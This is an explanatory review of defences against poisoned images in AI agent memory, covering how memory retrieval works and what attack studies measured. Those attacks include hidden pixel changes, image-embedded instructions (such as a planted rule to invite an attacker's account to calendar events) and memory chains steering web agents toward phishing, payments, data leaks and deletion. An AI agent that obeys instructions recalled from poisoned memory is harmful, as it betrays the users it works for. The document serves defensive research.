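# Defences against poisoned images and other media stored in AI agent memory

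## How an agent stores images and where a check can stand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, often with access to tools, files and past conversations. According to *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory systems, a language model retains nothing from one run to the next and can only work with what fits in its context window, the limited amount of material it can process at once. Developers therefore add persistent memory, a store outside the model that keeps content from one session for use in later ones. When a new question comes in, the system searches the store and copies what it finds into the context window.

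Agents' memory stores now hold images as well as text. *Mem-Gallery* (Bei, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations with images, found that keeping visual information in memory helps the agent. Storing images also lets an attacker plant a poisoned image, which is made or altered to mislead the agent when it is recalled from memory. Defences check for such images at some point between the upload and the agent's answer. Only a handful of papers, all from 2026, study these defences directly, and they mostly test simulated agents, though some results from text-only memory also apply.

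### From upload to answer

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) gives the example of a target that is a dietary assistant, to which a user might send a photo of lunch. The paper describes the storage process in a form general enough to cover most systems.

The agent stores each turn of the conversation as a unit containing the user's message, the agent's reply and the picture. In many systems, a model that accepts images first writes a caption, such as "rice with grilled salmon and broccoli". Then an encoder, a separate neural network, converts the turn into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing an image or text. The encoder is trained to give similar lists to items with similar content. Four of the five memory systems that Bouzidi and colleagues tested use an encoder called GME, which receives each picture at no more than 224 pixels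 on the longer side and returns 1,536 numbers. Because the same encoder handles text and pictures, a typed question can match a photo directly. The system stores the embedding with the content of the turn.

Three weeks later the user asks which recent lunches contained fish. The encoder turns this question into an embedding *q*, and the system compares it with the embedding *e* of every stored item *i* by cosine similarity:

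$$\cos(q, e_i) = \frac{q \cdot e_i}{\|q\|\,\|e_i\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths as vectors, so the score depends only on their directions. A score of 1 means the two lists point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The system ranks all stored items by this score and takes the *k* highest, hence "top k".

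A toy example using vectors of two numbers instead of 1,536 illustrates the rule. Let the question be (1, 0), the lunch photo (0.8, 0.6), a restaurant receipt (0.6, 0.8) and a photo of a dog (0, 1). The three stored items score 0.8, 0.6 and 0. With *k* = 2, the lunch photo and the receipt go into the context window and the dog photo is left out. The model then writes its answer with the two retrieved items as background.

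The formula does not account for whether an item is true, who supplied it or how old it is. *MMA* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness, since many memory systems treat all retrieved items as equally reliable. Top-k search can also run without a minimum score. The text-only system that Bhowmik (2026) used for measurements in *The Price of Safety* returned the ten most similar memories however low their scores, so a weak match could still reach the model if the store held nothing better.

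### What the store keeps

Systems differ considerably in what they store, and a check helps only if it acts on the version the agent will later use.

Four of the systems that Bouzidi and colleagues tested store the image itself. MuRAG keeps turns in a plain list. NGMemory makes each turn a node in a graph and links it to earlier nodes whose similarity exceeds 0.6. A search that finds one photo can then follow the links to others. For a question about coffee habits, it might find a photo of someone making coffee and, through it, a café photo that would not have reached the top k. AUGUSTUS also uses a graph, but labels each node with concepts from the turn's text and gives those labels half the weight in the ranking. UniversalRAG uses a model to decide, before any search, whether a question calls for text, images or no retrieval.

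The remaining system, Mem0, is a product that developers add to their own agents, and it converts images to text. In the tested version, one model call describes the picture in detail and another splits the description into standalone facts. Only the facts enter the searchable store, although the test set-up could reattach the original picture at recall. Mem0's current documentation, *Open Source Multimodal Support*, likewise says that a vision model extracts text and key details, which are stored as ordinary memories. One of its examples resembles the dietary assistant. A user sends a photo of a menu and mentions a peanut allergy, and later searches can combine the dishes with the allergy. If the model misreads the menu, the agent could be wrong about which dishes are safe for that user. The hosted version of Mem0 treats PDF files in much the same way.

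Google's Memory Bank, a managed memory service, also converts pictures to sentences. In an example from Google Cloud's *Generate memories*, a photo of a golden retriever with the message "This is my dog" becomes the memory "My dog is a golden retriever." The breed came from the picture, but the memory reads as if the user had typed it.

ChatGPT can keep an image both as a file and as text. According to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, it automatically saves eligible uploads as files for reuse in later chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a separate memory feature that can draw on saved memories, past chats and those same files. One photo may therefore exist as a file, as part of an old conversation and as a sentence in saved memory.

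### Why persistence changes the problem

In a chat without memory, a malicious picture has to mislead the model immediately, and its effect ends with the session. If the agent has persistent memory, the attacker needs only one successful write. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that the same false content then returns whenever a later question retrieves the item, with no visible sign to the user that anything is wrong. In one of their scenarios, an attacker alters a photo of a meal that contains an allergen, and the assistant stores a memory of an allergen-free meal. The assistant may give harmful advice based on that memory long after anyone last looked at the photo.

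*Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026), a study of simulated shopping, interior design and travel assistants, divides the life of a poisoned image into four stages. The image first sits in the store without effect, until the agent retrieves it for a related question. It then steers the agent's plan towards the attacker's goal. Finally, the agent's recommendations feed back into the system and strengthen the image's influence on later ones.

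That last stage is one example of a wider problem, which is that stored content gets copied. Google Cloud's Memory Bank merges new information with what it already holds about a user, and the company says this can delete an older memory that the new information contradicts. This is useful when a user moves house, but a false fact taken from an image could also remove a true one. In its overview of the service, *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, Google Cloud warns that an agent may act in future sessions on false information stored earlier. The service does keep revisions, so a developer can trace how a memory changed.

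A single input can also produce several stored records. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports extracting memories from non-conversational JSON payloads* (2026) describes four kinds of long-term memory that Amazon's agent memory service derives from an input: facts, user preferences, summaries and records of episodes. The announcement covers structured data and conversations, not pictures, but an error in a source could reach several records in the same way. Less than three weeks later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026) introduced an option to extract long-term memories without keeping the submitted content as a short-term event. Anyone who later wants to compare a suspicious memory with its source would then have to find the source elsewhere.

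Deleting the original picture is therefore not enough. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered detail to delete the saved memory and the chat where the detail first appeared, and to clear the detail from the memory summary, other chats, Library files and connected apps.

Storing items gives the defender a second chance to catch a poisoned one, because an item that passed the checks at upload can still fail a check at recall. Checking at recall takes more judgements, though, since a system judges each item once when it is stored but again every time a search retrieves it. In Bhowmik's text-only runs, each check on writing required 2,250 judgements, while the check on recall required 7,650 over the same conversations.

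### Where a check can act

The earliest check can examine the pixels, before any model has captioned or encoded the picture. A program can score the file for signs of tampering. It can also purify the file, which means altering it to remove hidden disturbances while keeping what the picture shows. The caption, the embedding and the stored copy all come from the cleaned version if the system then discards the original. However, a pixel check does little against an unaltered photo of a false label.

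Once a model has turned the picture into words, a filter can examine the caption or extracted text, and developers can reuse tools made for text. Google Cloud, for instance, recommends its Model Armor product for inspecting prompts on their way to Memory Bank. However, a picture that misleads the captioning model yields a fluent, ordinary caption that is wrong. Search may also rely on more than the caption. Bouzidi and colleagues tried a text filter that blocked 17 of 20 planted captions. In UniversalRAG, it cut retrieval of the poisoned entries from 93.8% of test questions to 18.8%. In the graph-based NGMemory, the attack changed answers as often as before, because the search could still find the entry from the rest of the stored turn.

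Next, a rule or a model decides whether the candidate memory should enter the store. It can draw on the whole turn, the sender's identity and the memories already there. Memory Bank makes this kind of decision for every input, storing only information that matches a configured topic, such as personal details or preferences. This checks relevance but not truth, so "I have no food allergies" would match the topic even if it were false.

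Checks on pixels, on text and on the decision to write are all write-time checks, which happen before an item enters persistent memory. A retrieval-time check happens when a stored item is retrieved, before the agent acts on it. The user's question is available by then, so the system can test what difference the item makes. Qian's defence runs the agent with and without the memory and compares the two plans. Lu and colleagues instead score each retrieved item by its source, its age and its agreement with the other items. But some of the evidence may have been lost since the upload. If the store keeps only text facts, for example, there are no pixels left to inspect. Bhowmik notes that a write-time check can use the full turn and its speaker, while the retrieval-time check in those experiments had only a short extracted string.

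At any of these points, the check can be a fast filter or a deliberative check. A fast filter applies a low-compute automatic score or rule to every incoming item. In a deliberative check, a model reasons more slowly about the item, the evidence for it or its effect.

### Counting errors and successes

Many checks produce a score and flag an item when the score crosses a threshold. A flagged item is a true positive if it is poisoned and a false positive if it is harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. That aim needs to be specified, since it could be getting the item written to memory, getting it retrieved or changing the agent's output.

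Suppose ten photos reach the dietary assistant and five are poisoned (real traffic would contain far fewer poisoned ones). A write-time check blocks every photo it flags.

| | Uploaded | Flagged | Written | Retrieved by a later test question | Changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless | 5 | 1 | 4 | not counted | not counted |

The check flags two of the five poisoned photos, a true positive rate of 40%. It also flags one of the five harmless photos, a false positive rate of 20%, so one of its three alarms is false. Attack success is 60% at writing, 40% at retrieval and 20% in the output.

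Four of the five attacks failed, but the check stopped only two of them. Of the other two, one failed because no question retrieved it, and one because the model still gave the right answer. Measuring a defence's contribution requires the same figures for the same agent without the defence.

An agent can retrieve poisoned entries much more often than it repeats their false claims. Bouzidi and colleagues planted false memories in UniversalRAG, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The system retrieved the poisoned entry for 90.0% of the test questions, but the false claim appeared in only 48.8% of the answers. They also report a conditional success rate, which counts only the questions where retrieval succeeded. In the ten-photo example, that rate would be one in two, or 50%.

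Whether an attack "changed the output" can be measured loosely or strictly. Qian counts every recommendation that closely matches the attacker's goal as a goal hit, including any the agent might have made anyway. A stricter measure counts only the hits that Qian traces to the poisoned memory by comparing runs with and without it. For undefended agents, the rates were 85.1% and 82.3%, so the choice of measure made little difference. It could matter more if the attacker were promoting something the agent already tended to recommend.

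False positives depend just as much on the unit. Bhowmik ran text-only defences on harmless conversations, so every alarm was false. The check on recall dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but each question drew on ten memories, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. When a check at writing wrongly blocks a turn, it also changes which memories the system extracts from later turns. For that reason, Bhowmik did not count a 4.7-point rise in accuracy under one of the defences as a benefit.

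## Kinds of poisoned image and the traces they leave

A poisoned image can mislead an agent in three main ways. It may carry pixel changes too small for a person to notice, which move its embedding towards that of other content. It may contain written instructions, in plain print or in text so faint that people overlook it. Or it may be an unaltered picture of something false, such as a wrong label. Each leaves different evidence, and an attacker can combine them.

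### Pixel changes too small to see

A digital picture records each pixel as three colour values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A person would notice almost no difference if each value changed slightly. But an encoder combines all the values, so thousands of small changes that shift the embedding in the same direction can move it a long way. In the earlier example, the dog photo had the embedding (0, 1) and scored 0 for the question about lunch. If an attacker shifted that embedding to (0.96, 0.28), the photo would score 0.96 and outrank the real lunch photo, although it would still look like a dog.

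A pixel check provides the most direct evidence of such changes, whereas a caption filter receives only a normal caption for the wrong picture. Checking the sender's identity may not help either. Bouzidi and colleagues describe attackers who alter a user's own photo on its way to the agent, for example through a compromised image host, so the upload still comes from a trusted person. At recall, a check could detect that a dog photo keeps appearing for questions about food, or that the agent's plan changes when the photo is absent.

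Qian used ShopBench-Agent, a simulated recommendation service, to measure what such pictures do to undefended agents. Its 1,000 sessions cover shopping (500), interior design (300) and travel planning (200). Scripted users talk to the agent over several turns, and the agent retrieves five memories for each request. The attacker can upload pictures like any other user but cannot edit the memory store. When someone asks for home office furniture, for example, a poisoned lifestyle photo might steer the agent towards a product the attacker wants to sell.

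This test produced the undefended rates given earlier, 85.1% for goal hits and 82.3% for the stricter measure, which counts only hits attributed to the poisoned memory. Qian counts a goal hit when the text embeddings of the recommendation and the attacker's goal have a cosine similarity above 0.75. For the stricter measure, Qian supplements the runs without the memory with a second test that removes the target products from the catalogue. Qian attributes the hit to the memory if the agent still picks something similar from the same brand or category, and treats the original recommendation as a genuine match if the agent moves to an alternative.

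Both figures depend on judgement calls. Three annotators reviewed 500 attacks and judged that 78.1% had succeeded through the memory. Moving the similarity cut-off between 0.70 and 0.80 shifted the hit rate by about eight points in either direction, which is more than the gap between the two measures. The success rate still stays above 75% on every version.

The attacker did not need to predict the exact question or know the encoder. The stricter rate was 61.2% when only 30% of the real questions overlapped with those the attacker had prepared for. It averaged 68.8% when the attacker had prepared the picture on a different encoder from the memory system's, compared with 81.2% when the encoders matched. Qian tested only still images and lists audio and video as unexplored.

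A smaller pixel change is harder to see but less effective. Qian compared three limits on how much any colour value could change and asked people to rate how well the change was hidden, with 5 as the best score. The main results above use the middle limit.

| Largest change to a colour value | Share of the full range | Success attributed to memory | Goal-hit rate | Hiddenness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
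| 4/255 | 1.6% | 61.2% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 82.3% | 85.1% | 4.2 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 89.7% | 91.2% | 3.4 |

Raising the noise level from 4/255 to 8/255 increased attributed success by 21.1 points and reduced hiddenness by 0.3 points. The next doubling increased success by only 7.4 points and reduced hiddenness by 0.8. Even the smallest change succeeded in about three cases out of five. An attacker therefore has little reason to use the most visible setting, and a defence that works only on strong noise would miss the more likely attacks.

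Bouzidi and colleagues used a limit of 16/255 throughout and call the result imperceptible, but Qian's raters gave that limit 3.4 out of 5. The rating may not carry over, because the two studies used different pictures and methods, but it suggests that Bouzidi's altered pictures could be easier to spot than a careful attacker's.

### When the surrounding text contradicts the picture

An agent usually stores a picture with a message and a reply, which may reveal what the picture originally showed. Bouzidi and colleagues designed their attack, Lucid, to test whether that text reveals the original content.

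In the contradicted case, the conversation already describes the real picture. In one of their examples, a user shares photos of a dog called Milo and asks about his breed, and the assistant replies that he looks like a Cocker Spaniel. The attacker's version of the photo later leads the agent to call Milo a Brittany Spaniel. Because the text of the stored turn names one breed and its picture points to another, a write-time check that compares the two could catch the mismatch.

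In the uncontradicted case, the altered picture introduces a new topic. A user uploads a picture of pesto pasta with Parmesan and asks the agent to remember their allergies, but the agent mistakes the dish for a bowl of fruit. When the user, who is allergic to dairy, later asks whether the dish was safe, the attacker's planted answer is "yes". Nothing else in memory mentions the meal, so a text check would find no inconsistency and the defender would have to examine the picture. The other pictures in this test lead to wrong street names, wrong authors and unsafe advice about exercise after surgery.

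The researchers ran both cases on five memory systems, using conversations from the Mem-Gallery benchmark and GPT-4o as the model that writes the answers.

| Memory system | Contradicted: answer resembled the attacker's target | Uncontradicted: answer contained the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| AUGUSTUS | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| Mem0 | 61.8% | 37.5% |
| MuRAG | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| NGMemory | 37.2% | 81.3% |
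| UniversalRAG | 79.3% | 56.3% |

The reported averages are 61.6% for the contradicted case and 58.4% for the uncontradicted one, although the five uncontradicted rates in the table average 58.8%. The two averages measure different things. An answer can resemble the attacker's target without stating anything false, so the averages do not show which case is more dangerous.

Much of the variation comes from how often each system retrieves the altered entry. NGMemory has the lowest success rate in the contradicted case, where it retrieved the entry for 41.9% of questions, and the highest in the uncontradicted case, where it retrieved the entry for every question. In the contradicted case, the success rate in each of the five systems is about 89% of its retrieval rate, so differences in retrieval account for almost all of the differences in success.

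In the contradicted case, the attack reduced correct answers by 16.7% to 17.5%, depending on the system, which is less than one might expect from the 61.6% figure. Bouzidi and colleagues explain that the model could often recover the answer from the conversation's text. Contradicting text therefore gives the agent some protection even without a check, and it gives a check something to compare.

Each uncontradicted rate may be based on only 16 pictures. The researchers planted that many in each set of conversations, and every rate in that column is a multiple of one sixteenth. If each rate comes from a single set, one picture changes it by more than six percentage points.

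Pixel changes may also not account for all of the effect. The paper presents Lucid as an attack through the image alone, but according to its appendix, the test also replaced the stored caption. In the Milo example, the new caption names the wrong breed at the beginning and the end. In a real system, the captioning model would have to produce the wrong caption itself, so the measured success could overstate what altered pixels achieve on their own.

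Without defences, the four systems that keep images kept every planted entry in the uncontradicted test. In the contradicted test, the old and new versions of the stored entries shared roughly 90% of their words, so a simple text comparison would show only a minor edit.

The model that reads the picture can greatly reduce the attack's success, but not reliably. In the contradicted case, UniversalRAG retrieved the altered entry for 80.8% of questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave answers resembling the attacker's target for only 6.0%, though the quality of its answers still fell. In the uncontradicted case, the same model repeated the false claim 56.3% of the time.

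### Instructions inside the picture

An image can also contain a written command. The agent reads it while doing another task and may store it as if the user had asked for it. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested this on two locally run agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, each with three language models. They paired each of 30 ordinary quiz questions with each of four malicious rules, making 120 items, and produced every item as plain text, a PDF and an image.

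The user asks the agent only to answer a quiz question in a file. The file also contains an instruction to remember a rule, such as inviting a particular account to every new calendar event. If the agent stores the rule, the attacker can learn about appointments the user makes in later sessions. The test used a simulated workspace with email, a calendar, shared documents and forms.

The table shows how often the agent wrote the rule to persistent memory.

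| Format | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 91.4% | 99.4% |
| PDF | 61.9% | 67.2% |
| Image | 47.5% | 54.5% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that attacks using images and PDFs succeeded less often because the agent needs a separate tool to read these files, which makes it more likely to treat their content as untrusted. About half of the image attacks still succeeded.

Monitoring only the session in which the file arrives would miss many of these attacks. With images on Claude Code, private information leaked during that session in 21.7% of runs, while the agent stored the rule in 47.5%. The agent also answered the quiz question correctly in 88.1% of the image runs, so the user would usually have no reason to be suspicious.

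Across all three formats, the stored rule caused a leak in later sessions in 81.7% of trials on Claude Code and 55.5% on OpenClaw. The Claude Code figure is higher than that agent's overall write rate of 66.9%, so these trials evidently cover only cases where the rule was already in memory. Leak rates ranged from 30.8% to 92.5% depending on the language model.

A check for pixel noise would probably miss clearly printed text, and purification should preserve the text because it is part of what the picture shows. A text filter has a better chance of catching it if the system first extracts the words from the image. Comparing the proposed memory with the user's request provides stronger evidence, because the user asked a quiz question and the memory is a standing rule about calendar invitations. Once the agent has stored that rule as a plain sentence, it looks like a user preference, but a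 retrieval-time check could still detect a guest the user never asked to invite.

Faint text is harder to extract. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines it with pixel changes to attack web agents, which use websites by looking at screenshots. The attack plants a small group of linked memories. The agent recalls one when a certain visual mark appears on a webpage, and the links lead it to the others. Another memory contains the attacker's goal, and a third contains a picture designed to make the agent put the recalled memory ahead of the user's request.

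The researchers tested three agent frameworks, four models and four malicious goals: sending the user to a phishing page, making an unauthorised payment, leaking private data and deleting data. They recorded how often the agent retrieved the planted memory, how often it then followed that memory, and how often the whole attack worked. The retrieval rate exceeded 90% in 47 of the 48 combinations, but the success rate for the whole attack ranged from 22.5% to 99.2%.

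Both extremes came from GPT-5.4 in the same framework. The attack almost always worked when the goal was phishing. When the goal was data leakage, the agent retrieved the planted memory in 53.6% of trials and followed it in 42.1% of those, for an overall success rate of 22.5%. An attack's success rate for one malicious goal can therefore be a poor predictor of its success rate for another.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each part of the attack contributes. In one configuration, the attack succeeded 73.6% of the time with only ordinary text in the planted memories. Adding faint text to the picture raised that to 84.9%, and adding pixel changes raised it to 94.0%. If those figures carry over, the attack would still work almost three times in four after the picture was perfectly cleaned, so the defender would also need to check the text linked to the picture.

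The attack leaves few signs during ordinary use, because the agent rarely retrieves the planted memories without the visual mark. The agent's success rate on normal tasks is not a reliable warning either, since after poisoning it fell from 17.7% to 11.8% in one setting and rose from 23.5% to 41.2% in another. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the agent, so these changes are probably noise from a small set of tasks. The study assumes that the attacker can insert memories directly, so its results do not show how many would get past a check when memories are saved.

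### Ordinary pictures with false content

The last kind of poisoned image contains false information and needs no hidden changes or commands. It could be a photo of a packet with the wrong ingredients on its label, or a scanned page with the wrong author's name. Huang and colleagues' PDFs do not test this kind because they contain instructions rather than false facts.

The closest evidence comes from Bouzidi and colleagues, who compared their main attack with a version that used an unaltered picture of the false content, such as an ordinary photo of a fruit bowl in the pasta example. In the uncontradicted case, the agents repeated the false claim an average of 58.8% of the time across the five memory systems with either kind of picture. The attack therefore did not need hidden pixel changes to work, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the image because the unaltered pictures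 came with a matching false caption.

The same comparison is less useful in the contradicted case because the success rate for unaltered pictures equals the retrieval rate by construction, so it cannot show whether the model treated the pictures as accurate.

Purification would keep the false content because the picture itself shows it, and a caption filter would receive an accurate description of the picture. Checks that use other evidence have a better chance of catching the false claim. Before saving the memory, a system could compare the claim with existing memories, ask the user to confirm it or look for an independent source. If the claim is new and no other source covers it, even a careful check may find no reason to reject it.

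When an agent recalls a memory, the system can test whether that memory changes the agent's plan. A large change does not prove that the memory is poisoned, because true memories also change plans. For example, a genuine note about a peanut allergy should change which restaurant dishes the agent recommends.

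## Fast anomaly filters

Some fast filters for pictures measure how much a picture differs from the user's other pictures, how badly a program rebuilds it, or how much a model's output changes after the picture is lightly edited. Others extract any text in the picture and check it for commands. Most of these methods come from research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "ship" or "dog". When Qian tested six detectors on poisoned images in an agent's memory, none prevented more than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

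### Distance from normal images

The input to this kind of filter is the picture's embedding, which a memory system computes anyway. The defender starts with a reference set of harmless pictures, either the user's own or a larger set from one category, such as food. The simplest score is the distance between the new embedding *x* and the average of the reference embeddings, called the centroid *μ*:

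$$d(x) = \|x - \mu\|$$

This score treats all directions alike, although normal pictures vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for that with the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Suppose four stored lunch photos have the embeddings (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their centroid is (0, 0). The first number has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently, so the Mahalanobis distance divides the first number by 3 before measuring the ordinary distance from the centroid. Two new pictures arrive, A at (4, 0) and B at (0, 3).

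| Picture | Distance from centroid | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Each stored photo | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| A | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| B | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A is the outlier by centroid distance, and B is more typical than the stored photos. Mahalanobis distance reverses this, because the stored photos vary widely in the first number but never come near 3 in the second. A filter with a Mahalanobis threshold of 2 would accept A and flag B.

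Σ is hard to estimate for real embeddings. For the 1,536-number embeddings described earlier, it has almost 1.2 million distinct values, too many to estimate reliably from one person's photos. The defender can pool pictures from many users, or use shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. A single centroid also suits few users. If someone stores both meals and holiday photos, the centroid falls between the two groups, where there may be no pictures. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance from a new picture to the few stored pictures most similar to it.

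These scores are quick to compute. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) timed nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis filters at about 6 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, including the time to run the encoder.

Their own detector uses more of the encoder's output by comparing the picture with 70 short text prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. A normal food photo should score high on the food prompts and show a familiar pattern of scores on the rest, while an altered one may also score high on food but show an unusual pattern on the rest. The detector condenses the pattern into 43 numbers, including squared Mahalanobis distances for the two strongest categories, and a small neural network turns these into one score. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set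 of small pictures, it caught 92.9% of altered images at a false positive rate of 5%. The attacker in that test did not take the detector into account.

### Reconstruction error

MagNet works on pixels. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a shorter code and then rebuilds it. Developers train the network on clean pictures only, so it learns to rebuild what such pictures usually contain. The score is the difference between the original picture *x* and the rebuilt one:

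$$r(x) = \|x - \mathrm{AE}(x)\|$$

An autoencoder that has never learnt to reproduce a hidden disturbance should leave it out of the reconstructed image, which raises the anomaly score. However, at Qian's main setting, no colour value changes by more than 8 levels out of 255, so leaving out the whole disturbance adds at most 8 levels of error per value. An autoencoder can make larger errors on a harmless photo of a printed menu or a patterned carpet, because fine detail is hard to compress.

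*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu et al., 2024) tested MagNet against attacks on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Half of the 2,000 test images were clean and half were attacked, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. MagNet was right 51% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and the attack.

### Change after a light edit

Slightly blurring or recompressing a picture can disrupt an attacker's tiny changes while leaving the subject recognisable, so a large shift in its embedding afterwards is a warning sign. In the earlier example, an attacker moved a dog photo's embedding from (0, 1) to (0.96, 0.28). If a blur moves it back to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity between the embeddings from before and after is 0.80. A clean photo might score 0.98, so a threshold of 0.90 would separate the two.

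Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, build a filter on this principle. It makes ten edited copies of each picture by cropping it, masking some pixels, blurring it or compressing it as a JPEG. The vision encoder then processes the original and the copies together, and the filter averages the similarities:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos\big(z(x),\, z(T_k(x))\big)$$

Here *z* is the encoder and *T*ₖ is one of the edits. The filter flags the picture if the average falls below a threshold. Kadvil and colleagues set this threshold so that 5% of clean images would fail, which requires no examples of attacks. If a picture is flagged, the model captions the original and all ten copies, and a second check tests whether the captions disagree.

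Across three small vision-language models and three attacks, the two checks together flagged 91.2% to 99.9% of attacked images and 4% to 7% of clean ones. Captioning an image took 1.8 seconds without the defence and 1.9 seconds when the image passed the first check. The second check added about 18 seconds, but only around one in twenty clean images needed it.

Those are good results, but the attacks aimed to change captions, not to influence a memory search, and they were not designed to defeat this filter. One of them, M-Attack, uses crops when it creates the altered picture. When Kadvil and colleagues used crops alone to recover the correct caption, the result scored 0.359 for similarity to the true description, compared with 0.360 for no defence. The full mixture of edits raised this to 0.673. This test measured caption repair, not detection, but it suggests that an attack prepared for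 one kind of edit can survive it.

Detection also depends on which edits are made and which outputs are compared. Feature squeezing, an older method, compares a model's output for the original with its output for a simplified copy. Fares and colleagues adapted it to captions and found it right only 51% to 65% of the time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far got their largest single improvement from checking stability under small shifts, mild blur and contrast changes. Adding those measurements to the basic category scores raised detection from 74.1% to 88.3% at the same 5% false positive rate.

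### Redrawing the picture from its caption

MirrorCheck tests whether a model's caption fits the picture. An image generator draws a new picture from the caption, and one or more encoders compare the two pictures by cosine similarity. For example, an altered photo of pesto pasta might make the model write "a bowl of fruit". The generator would then draw fruit, and the similarity would be low if the encoders still represented the altered photo as pasta.

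How well this works depends on the model that writes the caption. The figures below are for one version of the filter, which uses three randomly chosen encoders, against the same type of attack.

| Captioning model | Average similarity, clean | Average similarity, attacked | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.705 | 0.473 | 93.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.548 | 66.0% |

With MiniGPT-4, the clean and attacked scores are too close together for any threshold to separate them well. Fares and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold for each generator and encoder.

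The method takes about 15 seconds per image, which is fast only compared with human review. Generating the picture takes 5 seconds and comparing it takes about 10. Using fewer generation steps cuts the total to 1.2 seconds, with what Fares and colleagues describe as a small loss of accuracy.

The filter has a further gap when used for agent memory, because it can only catch attacks that make the caption wrong. If pixel changes move the embedding used for search but the model still describes the picture correctly, the redrawn picture will match the original and the score will look normal. An unaltered photo of false content would pass for the same reason.

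### Reading the words in a picture

To screen an image for written commands, a program extracts the text with optical character recognition or a vision-language model, then decides whether it contains an instruction. *SnapGuard* (2026), a study of agents that work from screenshots, uses several such detectors for comparison. In one group, a vision-language model extracts the text and a language model reasons about the action it calls for. Another method, which takes less computation, converts the extracted text to an embedding and applies logistic regression, a weighted sum that yields a probability of attack.

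Reading clearly printed text is now the easier part of filtering. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports a test in which researchers overlaid instructions on pictures and asked models to extract them. Most models detected over 80% of the instructions. The extracted wording was also close to the original, with a Jaccard score (the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both) above 0.85. Text as faint as MemVenom's would be a harder test.

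Deciding what the words mean is harder. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 detectors on attacks against web agents, using text samples, 2,022 malicious images and 948 harmless ones. Some detectors had moderate to high accuracy when the attack contained an explicit instruction or a visible change to the image, but they largely failed when it had neither.

A text filter can fail even when it reads everything, because misleading text need not contain an instruction. In one attack in the collection, the attacker alters a product photo so that the agent's captioning model writes a misleading caption. Human annotators found an explicit instruction in only 94 of 298 such captions, which leaves 204 with no command for a filter to detect. Liu and colleagues also found that text and image filters each catch some attacks that the other misses. Combining them caught more attacks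 but slightly increased false alarms.

False alarms are likely because harmless pictures also contain instructions. A screenshot of a recipe is a list of commands, and the user may have uploaded it so that the agent would remember them. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) argues that the same on-screen command can fit one request and conflict with another, so the words in the image are not enough to classify it. The filter also needs the user's request, as with the calendar rule in Huang and colleagues' quiz file. But comparing a command with the user's purpose takes some reasoning, which slows the check.

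### Results on stored images

Qian ran the six detectors on ShopBench-Agent, the simulated recommendation service. The table's success rates use Qian's stricter measure, which counts only hits attributed to the poisoned memory. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that each detector prevented.

| Detector | Attack success | False positive rate | Delay | Successful attacks prevented |
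|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | – | – | – |
| MagNet | 68.4% | 4.2% | 0.08 s | 17% |
| CLIP anomaly (embedding distance) | 71.2% | 5.8% | 0.02 s | 13% |
| Statistical divergence | 62.8% | 7.3% | 0.12 s | 24% |
| STRIP | 69.2% | 5.2% | 0.15 s | 16% |
| Spectral Signatures | 71.5% | 4.5% | 0.08 s | 13% |
| Neural Cleanse | 74.8% | 3.8% | 2.1 s | 9% |

A filter that flagged pictures at random would prevent a share of attacks roughly equal to its false positive rate. All six filters do better than that, but most attacks still work. MagNet prevents attacks at about four times its false positive rate, and the CLIP anomaly score at a little over twice. Statistical divergence, which compares distributions, prevents the most attacks but also has the highest false positive rate. Qian reports only one operating point for each detector, so it is unclear whether statistical divergence is a better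 score or just has a stricter threshold.

STRIP, Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse were unlikely to detect Qian's attack, which alters only a stored picture and leaves the model unchanged. They were designed to detect backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model during training so that a secret mark in the input triggers a chosen output. Neural Cleanse searches the model for such a mark, and Spectral Signatures searches the training data for examples with unusual internal representations. STRIP blends the input with other pictures and flags it if the model's output hardly changes. VALD does the opposite and flags an input whose embedding changes too much.

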